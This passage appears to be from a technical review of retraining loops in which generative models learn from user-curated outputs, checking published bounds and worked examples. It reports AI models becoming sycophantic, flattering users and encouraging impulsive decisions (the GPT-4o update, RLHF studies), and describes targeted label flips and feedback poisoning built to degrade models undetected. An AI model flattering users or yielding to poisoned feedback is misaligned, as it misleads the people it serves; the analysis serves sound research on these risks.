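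The model loses this protection as it improves. Suppose it now produces only C and D, in equal shares. The average is 3.5, and s has fallen from 0.447 to 0.143. Honest selection would raise the average by only 0.07, while a user who always picks C gets outputs 0.5 below the average. A deviating share above 12.5% is now enough to make the average fall, half the share needed with all four pictures. Because the gain from honest selection shrinks with the variance, even a small, determined group can keep the average from reaching its maximum.

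Small pools weaken this attack because users can keep only what the service shows them. If 1% of outputs are bad, 96% of pools of four contain no bad output, so a saboteur shown one of these pools has to keep a good one.

### The published bounds

Wei and Zhang's main result on purely synthetic data, Lemma 3.3, covers pools of any size. It assumes that both rewards are bounded. Let r_min and r_max be the lowest and highest true reward, and r~_min and r~_max the lowest and highest deviating reward. The lower bound on the new average reads

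E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + (K − 1)/K · [(1 − φ) · Var_t(e^r) / e^{r_max} + φ · Cov_t(e^r, e^r~) / e^{r~_min}]

and the upper bound reads

E_{t+1}[e^r] ≤ E_t[e^r] + (K − 1)/K · [(1 − φ) · Var_t(e^r) / e^{r_min} + φ · Cov_t(e^r, e^r~) / e^{r~_max}]

The exact large-pool formula divides the covariance by E_t[e^r~], which lies between e^{r~_min} and e^{r~_max}. The lower bound divides it by e^{r~_min} instead. This makes a negative covariance as negative as possible, so the bound is correct, but it makes a positive covariance as large as possible, which is the wrong direction for a lower bound. The upper bound divides by e^{r~_max}, which makes a positive covariance as small as possible, the wrong direction for an upper bound. Both formulas therefore suit only negative covariance.

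A case with a known answer confirms this. Let the deviating reward equal the true one, so that nobody really deviates, and let the model produce two outputs of reward 0 and 1 equally often. The exponential rewards are 1 and 2.718, with mean 1.859 and variance 0.738. The true large-pool gain is 0.738 / 1.859 = 0.397. With φ = 0.5, the printed lower bound on the gain is

0.5 × 0.738 / 2.718 + 0.5 × 0.738 / 1 = 0.505

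which is more than the loop actually gains. The printed upper bound is also 0.505. If we count 90% of the selections as deviating, which changes nothing about how anyone selects, the lower bound becomes 0.69 and the upper bound 0.32. The lower bound is now above the upper one, with the true gain of 0.397 between them.

The mistake occurs late in the appendix proof. Wei and Zhang consider positive and negative covariance separately, dividing by e^{r~_max} in the first case and by e^{r~_min} in the second. They then merge the cases into one formula but keep only the constant for negative covariance. For large pools, exchanging r~_min and r~_max when the covariance is positive fixes the mistake. In the example, the corrected bounds on the gain are 0.27 and 0.74. The lemma in the conference proceedings still has the uncorrected constants from Wei and Zhang's May 2025 manuscript.

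A neighbouring lemma in the appendix has a more serious error. Its lower bound on the rise in the average of e^r is φ · Cov_t(e^r, e^r~), which should be divided by the mean of e^r~. In the example with φ = 0.5, adding 2.3 to every value of r~ changes no choice, but the bound then puts the new average at about 5.5 or higher, even though no output has an e^r above 2.72. The paper's result on mixing in real data builds on this lemma.

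### Why small pools are harder

Exchanging the constants does not repair the lemma for small pools. Let a_1 to a_K be the exponential true rewards in a pool and b_1 to b_K the exponential deviating rewards. A deviating selector changes the pool's average e^r by

the sum of (a_i − a_j)(b_i − b_j) over all pairs, divided by K · (b_1 + … + b_K)

With one reward, every term is a square, so replacing the denominator by its largest possible value gives a lower bound. With two rewards, a pair contributes a negative term whenever the rewards disagree about which output is better. A larger denominator brings these negative terms closer to zero, so the same replacement can overestimate the result.

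The covariance measures only the balance between agreeing and disagreeing pairs, not whether the disagreements occur in pools with a small denominator, where their effect is large. Suppose a model produces three outputs equally often, with e^r of 3, 1 and 3 and e^r~ of 1, 20 and 100. The covariance is positive, about 13.6, and in a large pool deviating selection alone raises the average e^r by 0.34.

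With pairs, the same users lower it by 0.05. When they choose between the outputs with e^r~ of 1 and 20, they almost always keep the one with 20, which is the bad one. When they choose between those with 20 and 100, they keep the good one only five times out of six. The large difference between 20 and 100 dominates the covariance, but each pair leads to only one choice, however large the difference is.

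In the example, honest selections offset this loss unless more than 81% of selections deviate. If the true qualities are closer together, with e^r of 1.1, 1 and 1.1, the average falls when φ exceeds 29%.

The printed bounds can also fail when the covariance is not positive. With e^r values of 3, 1 and 3, changing the e^r~ values to 1, 100 and 199 makes the covariance zero, so the covariance term vanishes from both bounds. Selecting from pairs by r~ still lowers the average e^r by 0.14.

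A valid lower bound for small pools has to divide the contribution of agreeing pairs by e^{r~_max} and that of disagreeing pairs by e^{r~_min}, but the covariance alone does not give the two contributions separately. For a service such as Midjourney, with four pictures per prompt, the sign of the covariance therefore suggests the direction of the next round but does not guarantee it.

### Positive covariance and the maximum

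Wei and Zhang interpret their lemma as a condition for robustness. They write that if the covariance is positive, the average of e^r increases and converges to the maximum despite the deviating selections, and that if it is negative, the average may oscillate or move away from the maximum. For large pools, the exact formula supports the claim that the average increases when the covariance is positive, because both terms are at least zero and the honest term is positive as long as the outputs differ in true reward. Convergence to the maximum does not follow from this increase and is false in general.

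The following counterexample is this report's own calculation, not Wei and Zhang's. A model has three possible outputs with the values below.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward r | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Deviating reward r~ | −5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| e^r | 3.00 | 2.72 | 2.46 |
| e^r~ | 0.007 | 2.72 | 2.46 |
| Starting share | 0.5% | 50% | 49.5% |

Half of the selections follow the true reward, and half follow the reward of the deviating users. These users agree entirely with the true reward about the middle and worst outputs but strongly dislike the best one. They might be raters who like conventional pictures and reject an unusual style that most people would enjoy.

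In the first round, the average e^r is 2.592 and the average e^r~ is 2.577. The factor for the best output is

0.5 × 3.004 / 2.592 + 0.5 × 0.007 / 2.577 = 0.581

so its share falls from 0.5% to 0.29%. The factors for the middle and worst outputs are 1.052 and 0.952. Repeating the large-pool update gives the following table, whose last column shows the average if every selection followed the true reward.

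| Round | Best | Middle | Worst | Correlation | Average e^r | Average e^r, all honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500% | 50.0% | 49.5% | 0.38 | 2.592 | 2.592 |
| 1 | 0.290% | 52.6% | 47.1% | 0.55 | 2.597 | 2.598 |
| 2 | 0.168% | 55.1% | 44.7% | 0.68 | 2.603 | 2.605 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.92 | 2.621 | 2.625 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 0.99 | 2.649 | 2.656 |
| 20 | under 0.0001% | 88.2% | 11.8% | 1.00 | 2.688 | 2.707 |
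| 50 | under 0.0001% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.00 | 2.717 | 2.888 |

The average rises in every round, but it approaches 2.72, the value of the middle output, rather than the maximum of 3.00. Honest selection would also need many rounds, because the best output starts out rare and is only slightly better than the middle one. But by round 100 the best output would make up more than 99% of the honest model's outputs, while the mixed loop has practically eliminated it by round 20.

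The covariance is positive in the first round because the middle and worst outputs make up 99.5% of what the model produces, and the two rewards agree on them. These outputs contribute 0.0166 to the covariance, while the disagreement about the best output subtracts only 0.0053 because that output is rare. In each later round, the best output loses more than 40% of its share, while the contribution from the other two shrinks by at most 10%. The negative part therefore stays smaller than the positive part, and the covariance remains positive in every round.

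The correlation rises towards 1 as the loop drifts away from the true reward's maximum, because it measures agreement on what the model currently produces, and the output the two groups disagree on is becoming rarer. After ten rounds, a developer who compared the raters' choices with the true reward would find a correlation of 0.99 and an average only 0.007 below that of a loop in which all selection follows the true reward. The developer couldn't tell from either number that the best output had fallen to one in 50,000 of the model's outputs.

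Ferbach and colleagues' lemma that the share of near-optimal outputs never falls holds only for a single reward, so that step of the convergence proof is missing here. The half of the selection that follows the true reward favours the best output, but the other half almost never selects it, so its share falls even while the average reward rises.

Part of the original argument still holds. If the covariance is never negative and φ stays below a fixed value less than 1, every large-pool round adds at least (1 − φ) · Var_t(e^r) / e^{r\*} to the average, so the variance must go to zero for the same reason as with a single reward. These conditions guarantee that the average rises to some limit and that the outputs become equally good by the true reward, but they don't determine how good the outputs are.

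The counterexample depends on the best output being rare. If it had started with more than about 1.6% of the probability, and the other two had kept their proportions, the covariance would have been negative in the first round. But curation is most valuable when the best outputs are rare, since common ones need little boosting. In the example, the best output's share also falls when the pools are small, by 46% in the first round with pools of two.

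Negative covariance is no more reliable as a sign of failure. If a fifth of the users have the opposite taste, the two outputs with true rewards 1 and 0 have deviating rewards 0 and 1, and the correlation between the true and deviating rewards is −1 in every round. But the good output still grows from 10% to 74% after five large-pool rounds and continues towards 100%. The average true reward would fall only if s~ exceeded 4s, and the ratio of s~ to s starts at 0.46 and never rises above 2.72.

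## 2025: experiments with manipulated selection

Wei and Zhang also ran retraining loops in which part of the preference data was wrong. They used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes. In each of ten rounds the model generated 50,000 images, and 25,000 of them went into training the next model.

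The experiments used a classifier and no human participants. The classifier assigned each generated image to a class, and the true reward depended only on that class's position in the dataset's list. On CIFAR-10, an aeroplane scores 10, a car 9, and so on down to a truck, which scores 1. On CIFAR-100, the scores run from 100 to 1. The CIFAR-10 classifier labels 92.79% of real test images correctly and the CIFAR-100 classifier 72.63%, so the CIFAR-100 reward is a less accurate measure of what the images show.

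In every round, the researchers drew pairs of generated images and labelled the preferred one according to the true reward. They compared three treatments of these labels: leaving them unchanged (honest selection), flipping 20% at random, and flipping 20% chosen to make the covariance between e^r and the exponential of the reward learned from the altered labels as negative as possible. The third treatment also kept the learned reward close enough to the honest one to avoid detection.

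The average reward rose steadily on both datasets under honest selection but fell round after round under the targeted flips. The CIFAR-10 model ended up generating mostly horses and ships, whose true rewards were 3 and 2, and the CIFAR-100 model generated more images from the 40 lowest-ranked classes. The images stayed recognisable, so a developer who checked only image quality would have noticed little.

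### One round on CIFAR-10

Wei and Zhang compared the average rewards after a single round of honest selection and of five variants of the targeted flips. For reference, a model that makes all ten classes equally often has an average reward of 5.5, and honest selection raises this to 7.03 in an ideal loop that keeps one image from each of 25,000 pairs.

| Selection | Average true reward after one round |
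|---|---|
| None, classes equally common (calculated) | 5.50 |
| Honest, ideal loop with pairs (calculated) | 7.03 |
| Honest, experiment | 6.36 |
| Targeted flips of 20% of labels, experiment | 5.47 to 5.65 |

In one round, the targeted flips cancelled most or all of the gain from selection but hardly pushed the model below its starting point, and the decline came from repeated rounds.

The five variants' scores are too close together to rank them. Wei and Zhang describe two variants as relatively weak, but these scored 5.56 and 5.60, while the two they call consistently effective scored 5.60 and 5.65. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether such differences are due to chance.

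### Why 20% of labels is not a deviating share of 20%

In the theory, honest and deviating users choose separately, but according to the pseudocode in the appendix, the researchers train a single reward model on all the labels, including the altered ones, and use it to make every selection. The appendix describes no step in which honest users make the other 80% of the choices. In the theory's terms, the altered runs therefore have φ = 1, with the learned reward as r~.

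The difference is large enough to change the outcome. Suppose that a fifth of the choices on CIFAR-10 really came from hostile users, who always keep the worse image of a pair. When the two images come from neighbouring classes, an honest user keeps the better one 73% of the time, so it is still kept in 0.8 × 73% = 58% of all choices, and more often when the classes are further apart. The better class therefore gains on the worse one in every comparison, the average reward rises in every round, and the ideal loop ends with only aeroplanes. In the first round the average would rise from 5.5 to 6.39. Hostile users would have to make 48% of the choices to hold it at 5.5.

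Under honest selection, the experiment moved the model about 56% as far as the ideal loop does. If the same factor applied to the hostile case, a true φ of 0.2 would have given an average of about 6.0 after one round, above the 5.47 to 5.65 that the targeted flips produced. Larger pools don't close the gap either, since even with an unlimited pool, the average would settle near 8.2 if a fifth of the users always chose a truck.

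A reward model can magnify a small share of wrong labels because it generalises from them. If raters always mark down aeroplanes but judge everything else correctly, they get only 18% of the labels wrong, because that is the share of random pairs that compare an aeroplane with something else. But a reward model trained on their labels will put aeroplanes last in every selection it makes. *SAFER* (2025) reports a similar effect in reward models for language models. Flipping between 0.5% and 5% of the preference labels, chosen to damage judgements about safety, substantially lowered the reward model's performance on safety but largely preserved it on ordinary chat. That experiment altered one reward model and did not run a retraining loop.

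With φ = 1, the honest term drops out of the formula for the change in the average, and in a large pool the sign of the covariance alone determines whether the average of e^r rises. The experiment therefore tests the covariance more directly than one with a mixture of users would have. But Wei and Zhang don't report the covariance during the runs, and they plot the average of r instead of e^r. The two averages can move in opposite directions here, because an aeroplane's e^r is about 8,100 times a truck's. In a model that makes all classes equally often, aeroplanes and cars account for 86% of the total e^r, so the average of e^r depends little on the other eight classes.

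Two details of the design are also unclear. In the main text, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so a slightly worse image sometimes wins, but the pseudocode always labels the image with the higher reward as better. The appendix captions describe honest selection as filtering by r itself, while the pseudocode uses a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. If the captions are right, part of the gap between the honest and altered runs comes from having to learn a reward, rather than from the altered labels.

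### Random flips that do not average out

According to the theory, random flips should slow the loop but do no other harm. For neighbouring classes, the labels favour the better image 73% of the time. Flipping 20% of them at random lowers this to 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27% = 64%, so a reward model would still rank the classes correctly given enough comparisons.

The three CIFAR-10 runs with random flips gave different results. In one, the average reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, although the model still generated a reasonable share of aeroplanes and cars. In another, the reward was still rising in the later rounds, and in the third it gradually fell. Wei and Zhang attribute the variation to the randomness of the method.

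A more specific explanation is probably that the reward model repeats the same errors throughout a round. When users click at random, their errors are independent from pool to pool and cancel out over 25,000 selections. When the errors are in the labels, the reward model is trained on them and then used for every selection in the round. If chance has led it to score aeroplanes too low, it does so in all 25,000 selections, and the next generator makes fewer of them. Label noise then acts like a bias that changes from round to round, and its strength depends on how many comparisons the reward model learns from. The theorem's result about uncorrelated noise does not apply to a pipeline of this kind without a bound on the reward model's error.

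Three runs without error bars are too few to show how often random flips lead to a decline. The setting is also narrow, because CIFAR images measure only 32 by 32 pixels and the assumed user preferences follow the order of the dataset's class list, which real users' preferences would not. Wei and Zhang add that their attacker knows what fraction of the altered choices will reach the training set, which a real attacker might not. They also added real images to the altered data, which brought the class proportions closer to those in the real data but not to what users preferred. A smaller test, on eight clusters of points in a plane, ran for five rounds with 20% and 50% targeted flips, and its results appear only as scatter plots.

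### User approval as a training signal

The selection signal for a deployed language model can diverge from the goal even when nobody manipulates it. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

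OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already said that the update relied too much on short-term feedback.

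OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so approval probably correlates positively with quality over ordinary answers. The problem arises when agreeing with the user conflicts with being right, which an overall correlation can easily hide. OpenAI also weights its reward signals against one another. This is closer to a single blended reward than to a fraction φ of separate choices, and the deviating part has more influence in a blended reward.

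The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of signal. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who liked it. The measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, but it attributes the problem to the changes in this single update, not to drift that built up over the series.

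### How a learned reward favours agreement

The covariance also appears in a theory of sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let A equal 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let r~ be the reward learned from raters. In the notation used here, where regularisation strength 1/t corresponds to t large-pool rounds, RLHF changes the share of endorsing answers by

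Cov_0(A, e^{t·r~}) / E_0[e^{t·r~}]

with both quantities measured on the starting model. Suppose 30% of its answers endorse the belief, and the average e^r~ is 1.5 for these and 1 for the others. After one round the share is 0.3 × 1.5 / (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 39%.

Shapira and colleagues prove the formula for one RLHF update, but the equivalence between RLHF and curation extends it to a loop with a fixed reward. They also point out that a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change in sycophancy as optimisation becomes stronger. For instance, suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0.2 and every endorsing answer has a reward of 0, except for 1% of the endorsing answers, which have a reward of 3. The share of endorsing answers falls from 30% to 29.5% in round one, so a developer who measured sycophancy at that point would conclude that training reduces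 it. In round two, the share rises to 59%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong guess to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The endorsing answers received the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the prediction about direction, but the experiment selected answers from a fixed model and never retrained it on them.

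Thumbs ratings may encourage sycophancy more than ratings from independent raters do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy grows when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that shares it.

### Other evidence from user feedback

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and finds that users favourably rate conversations that could disempower them. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Because the study is observational and trains no model, it documents ratings that could distort training but does not measure their effect on a trained model.

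*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) provides a less worrying but very clear case. Researchers trained a language model to earn "Love" reactions from users, as predicted by a reward model. Messages like "bye, sending love!" had often received such reactions. The share of responses containing "bye" was 0.72% in the baseline, 2.0% when predicted reactions had moderate weight in training, and 2.8% when they had more. The last version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. According to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), the method also brought a gain in live use. The comparison shows the effect of stronger selection in one update, not the effect of successive rounds.

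*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) finds that a small amount of malicious feedback is enough to make a language model adopt false claims, even when it comes from ordinary users who can only write prompts and rate the model's answers. This supports Wei and Zhang's premise that saboteurs don't need access to a company's systems. The result doesn't show where many rounds of retraining would lead.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that automated scoring rules used in place of users can also amplify agreement during reinforcement learning if they treat validation and reduced correction as supportive or courteous. It makes this claim only about such rules, not about all training on AI feedback.

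### A loop in commercial use

A real loop over many rounds is much harder to find in public documents. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Meta, where a team developed 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025. In each cycle, it collected conversations with the current model, trained reward models on new preference data, and used those reward models to select responses for training the next version. Every version started again from Meta's Llama 3.1, so only the data and the reward models carried over from round to round.

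The goal was to increase engagement, measured by its breadth (how many users come back) and depth (how much they use the product). Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement in week-long randomised tests. Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and lowered depth by 2.9%. On user conversations, the reward model had scored version 12's responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model into a region where the reward model was unreliable.

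The learned reward matched the goal on outputs from earlier versions but not on those from version 12. The team then kept the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, ideally at 60%, and the next three versions improved engagement again. This cap limits how far one round can move the model, much as a small pool does in the theory. Retraining the reward model in each cycle probably helped too, since a fixed r~ would have carried the same error into every later round.

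Nie and colleagues also gave users' reactions a smaller role than trained annotators' preferences. They considered the reactions too noisy even after extensive filtering, and ended up using them only to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. These predictions helped them select training data. Engagement, however, is itself a proxy for what users want. If people keep talking to a model that flatters them, this would register as success in the randomised tests, so 15 rounds of measured improvement don't rule out flattery.

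## 2024 to 2025: what mixing in reference data does

In a loop without selection, real data in every round can keep the model close to the distribution it started from. In a loop with selection, the same data also hold back any improvement that the selection would bring. With a reference share of α and a reference distribution p_ref, the ideal update is

p_{t+1}(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · p_t(x) · H(x)

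where H(x) is again the factor for one round of selection. Instead of real data, the reference can also be outputs saved from the first model. Ferbach and colleagues give the reference data a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the selected outputs a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so α = 1/(1 + λ), and λ is the number of selected outputs for each reference example.

### A loop with half reference data

This example uses the model with two outputs of reward 1 and 0, large pools, and reference data in which the better output makes up 10%. Half of each round's training data comes from the reference. In the first round, honest selection raises the better output's share from 10% to 23.2%, and averaging this with the reference's 10% gives 16.6%. The table compares this loop with one in which every selection is reversed, so r~ is 0 for the better output and 1 for the worse one.

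| Round | Honest, no reference data | Honest, α = 0.5 | Reversed, no reference data | Reversed, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 16.6% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 45.1% | 22.6% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 94.3% | 32.0% | 0.1% | 6.2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 34.3% | under 0.001% | 6.2% |
| Limit | 100% | 34.4% | 0% | 6.2% |

In the honest loop, the better output's share stops rising at 34.4% because, from there, each round of selection raises it to 58.7% and mixing in the reference data brings it back to 34.4%. Selection without reference data would reach that share in about one and a half rounds, so with mixing, all the later rounds together add very little.

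The share of good outputs stays between 5% and 55% whatever the selector does, because half of the training data is always reference data, in which 10% of outputs are good. The selection still determines where in that range the share settles. If a fifth of the selections are reversed and the rest are honest, it settles at about 25%. Without reference data, the same mixture of users would eventually take it to 100%.

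### Two guarantees from 2024

Ferbach and colleagues proved two results for a loop that starts at the reference distribution and has honest selection. The first is that the average of e^r stays above its reference level in every later round:

E_t[e^r] ≥ E_ref[e^r] + α² · (1 − α) · (K − 1)/K · Var_ref(e^r) / e^{r\*}

Selection can increase the average reward only if outputs differ in reward. Without reference data, the variance of the reward goes to zero as the loop repeats. Mixing in reference data prevents this, unless all reference outputs have the same reward.

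In the long run, the factor in the bound improves from α²(1 − α) to α(1 − α). The gain is largest when there is little reference data, but this factor peaks at half reference data and vanishes as α approaches zero. The mismatch comes from a loose step in the proof, which assumes only that the model's variance is at least α² times the reference variance. It is at least α times the reference variance, because the variance of a mixture is never below the weighted average of the variances of its parts. With this correction, the long-run factor becomes 1 − α, which correctly falls as α rises. In the example, even the improved bound guarantees a gain of only 0.049 in the average of e^r, while the loop gains 0.42.

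The second guarantee limits how far the model can move. If α is greater than 1 − 1/K, then in every round

KL(p_t ‖ p_ref) ≤ log( α / [1 − K(1 − α)] )

The proof starts from the fact that one round of selection multiplies the probability of an output by at most K. Suppose that no output is more than M times as likely as in the reference data. After the next round, no output can be more than α + (1 − α) · K · M times as likely. This bound equals M when M = α / [1 − K(1 − α)], which is positive only if K(1 − α) is below 1. With pools of four and 80% reference data, M is 4, so no output ever becomes more than four times as common as in the reference data.

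This argument does not involve the reward, so the limit of K on one round's growth holds for any selector. The second guarantee therefore covers manipulated selection, but the first does not, because it requires selection to raise the average.

Mixing in reference data also keeps the model from losing outputs that the reference produces. Since a fraction α of the training data comes from the reference, every output keeps at least α times its reference probability. The divergence in the other direction, KL(p_ref ‖ p_t), therefore cannot exceed log(1/α) for any pool size and any α above zero. For α = 0.5, this limit is 0.69.

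### Ferbach and colleagues' runs with real data

Ferbach and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment on classifier confidence with λ = 1/2, so two thirds of the training data were real images. This time the classes stayed roughly equally common, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. The Fréchet inception distance changed much less than without real data, and precision still improved.

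The theory predicts this pattern, though the second guarantee may not apply to the run. The researchers don't give the pool size, but with pools of 20, as in the earlier estimate, the guarantee would need more than 95% real data. The classes stayed balanced with 67% real data, which suggests the condition is stricter than necessary.

In the paper's runs on points in a plane, the selector chose one point from each pair, and the model trained on equal amounts of real and selected data for five rounds. These settings are exactly on the boundary of the condition, not inside it. The model kept producing all eight clusters but put more points in the preferred one. In an ideal loop of this kind, if the selector always takes a point from the preferred cluster when the pair contains one, that cluster's share settles at √(1/8), or about 35%, up from 12.5% in the real data.

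### Raters who differ

Neither guarantee establishes that the model converges, because its distribution could stay within a fixed distance of the reference and still keep changing forever. Hongru Zhao, Jinwen Fu and Tuan Pham addressed the question of convergence in November 2025 in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*.

In their model, a selector judges output x by r(x) + ε(x), where ε is random and stands both for differences in taste and for inconsistency within one person. For large pools, only the average of the exponential matters:

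Q(x) = e^r(x) · average of e^ε(x)

If ε has the same distribution for every output, Q is e^r times a constant, and disagreement among raters does not change the ranking. Disagreement can change the ranking if some outputs divide opinion more than others. Suppose every rater gives picture A a reward of 1, while half give picture B a reward of 2 and half give it −1. B has the lower average reward, 0.5, but its Q is (7.39 + 0.37)/2 = 3.88, compared with 2.72 for A. A large-pool loop without reference data would converge to B.

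Zhao, Fu and Pham model disagreement by drawing ε separately for each output in a pool, as if a different person had scored each one. This doesn't describe a rater whose taste is consistent across the pool, or a group of hostile users who make a fixed share of the selections. The mixture of two rewards in Wei and Zhang's model describes those cases better.

The analysis covers four regimes, depending on whether pools are finite or infinite and whether the developer adds reference data.

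| | No reference data (α = 0) | With reference data (α > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool | Converges to the best outputs of the starting model. A small change in reward can replace the limit completely. | Converges to a unique limit if α > 1 − 1/K, and is then stable. No formula for the limit. Open for smaller α. |
| Infinite pool | Same limit and same instability. | Converges to a limit with an explicit formula and is stable, under mild conditions on α. |

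### Contraction

The finite-pool result with reference data depends on the update being a contraction, which means it brings any two distributions closer together by at least a fixed factor. Two companies might start with very different models but use the same reference data and the same kind of selector. If each round shrinks the distance between their models to at most 80% of what it was, the distance is at most 11% of its starting value after ten rounds and approaches zero as the rounds continue. Both models therefore converge to the same distribution, regardless of where they started.

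Zhao, Fu and Pham measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outputs. Selection can increase this distance. If two models differ by 1% and a pool holds four outputs, a difference has four chances to enter the pool, so the selected outputs can differ by up to 4%. Mixing in a share α of reference data, which are the same for both models, then multiplies the distance by 1 − α. With pools of K outputs, one full round multiplies the distance by at most K(1 − α), which is below 1 exactly when α exceeds 1 − 1/K.

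The share of reference data must be over half for pairs, over three quarters for pools of four such as Midjourney's, and over 95% for pools of 20. The threshold matches the one in Ferbach and colleagues' second guarantee because both proofs allow for the worst case, in which selection multiplies a quantity by K.

A note in the paper gives the wrong conversion for comparing the two conditions. It equates α with λ/(1 + λ) in Ferbach and colleagues' notation, but that is the share of selected outputs. The definitions in both papers give α = 1/(1 + λ), the share of reference data, and a later remark in the same paper uses this correct conversion. For pools of four, Ferbach and colleagues' condition λ < 1/3 means more than 75% reference data, but the note's conversion would give less than 25%.

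The contraction proof requires only a fixed rule for choosing from a pool and, like the bound on distance, does not use the reward. It therefore also applies when a constant share φ of selections follows a fixed deviating reward, so such a loop has a unique limit if α exceeds 1 − 1/K. The proof does not establish where that limit lies.

Zhao, Fu and Pham leave open whether the loop converges for finite pools when α is below the threshold of 1 − 1/K. The threshold probably doesn't mark where convergence fails. In the two-output example with honest selection, the loop converges for every pool size and every α above zero. The infinite-pool result also suggests this, because the threshold approaches 100% as K grows, yet with an infinite pool any positive α is enough if the reference data give some probability to the outputs with the highest Q. If those outputs have zero probability and near-best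 outputs are sufficiently rare, the proof requires α to exceed a positive minimum that depends on the distribution.

For infinite pools the limit has a formula:

p_∞(x) = p_ref(x) · α / [1 − (1 − α) · Q(x)/c]

Here c is the average of Q in the limiting model. In the two-output example c is 1.59, so the better output becomes 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 2.72/1.59) = 3.44 times as common as in the reference data, which again gives 34.4%. The factor is the sum of a series: α for reference data added in the current round, α(1 − α)Q/c for data added one round ago and selected once, and so on. Bad outputs remain common because each round adds new ones with the unselected reference data.

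Zhao, Fu and Pham also state that the average of Q rises in every round if the loop starts at the reference distribution. The average does rise in the example, but their lower bounds on the size of the rise are too high. With α = 0.1, the infinite-pool bound would eventually put the average at about 3.2, although neither output has an e^r above 2.72.

### Small changes in the reward

The paper's clearest argument for reference data concerns errors in the reward. Suppose the score used for selection is wrong by at most η for every output. Without reference data, even a tiny η can lead to a limit that shares no outputs with the limit under the correct score.

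For example, a model makes two pictures equally often, and their rewards are 1.00 and 0.99. The ideal loop ends with only the first picture. If the selector scores the first 0.006 too low and the second 0.006 too high, the loop ends with only the second.

This instability affects which outputs the model makes much more than how good they are. The loop with the wrong reward ends with a picture whose true reward is 0.01 lower. In general, if all the selection follows a score that is never off by more than η, the limit's true reward is at most 2η below the maximum, because an output further below could not have the highest score. The loop also changes the model slowly. With large pools, ten rounds take the first picture's share from 50% to 52.5% under the correct reward and to 49.5% under the wrong one.

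With reference data above the threshold, the total variation between the loop with the correct reward and the loop with the wrong one never exceeds

η · ρ / [4(1 − ρ)], where ρ = K(1 − α)

With pairs and 75% reference data, ρ is 0.5 and the bound is η/4. In the example, the two models can never differ by more than 0.15 percentage points. Mistakes in the reward have little effect because the loop barely responds to the reward. Even with the correct reward, it raises the first picture's share only from 50% to 50.04%. For infinite pools, Zhao, Fu and Pham prove that the difference between the models goes to zero as η does, but they don't give a formula for how fast.

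They use the term "superalignment" for a loop that improves in every round and is stable in this sense, and they call reference data essential for robustness against misspecified rewards. For small errors, that conclusion is sound if the goal is a stable distribution. But hostile users' reward differs greatly from the true one, so a bound proportional to η guarantees very little.

### Manipulated selection with reference data

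Wei and Zhang asked directly whether real data can defend a loop against manipulated selection. Their Lemma 3.4 assumes a constant deviating share φ and a model that starts at the real data. With λ replaced by α, it reads

E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_ref[e^r] + φ · (1/α) · [1 − (1 − α)^t] · Cov_min

where Cov_min is the lowest covariance between e^r and e^r~ in any round so far.

A direct calculation gives a different constant. Let D_t be the amount by which the average of e^r exceeds the reference level, so D_0 = 0. Selection adds at least φ · g, where g is the lowest value over the rounds of the covariance divided by the mean of e^r~. Mixing in reference data then multiplies everything above the reference level by 1 − α:

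D_{t+1} ≥ (1 − α) · (D_t + φ · g)

Adding up the rounds gives, for large pools,

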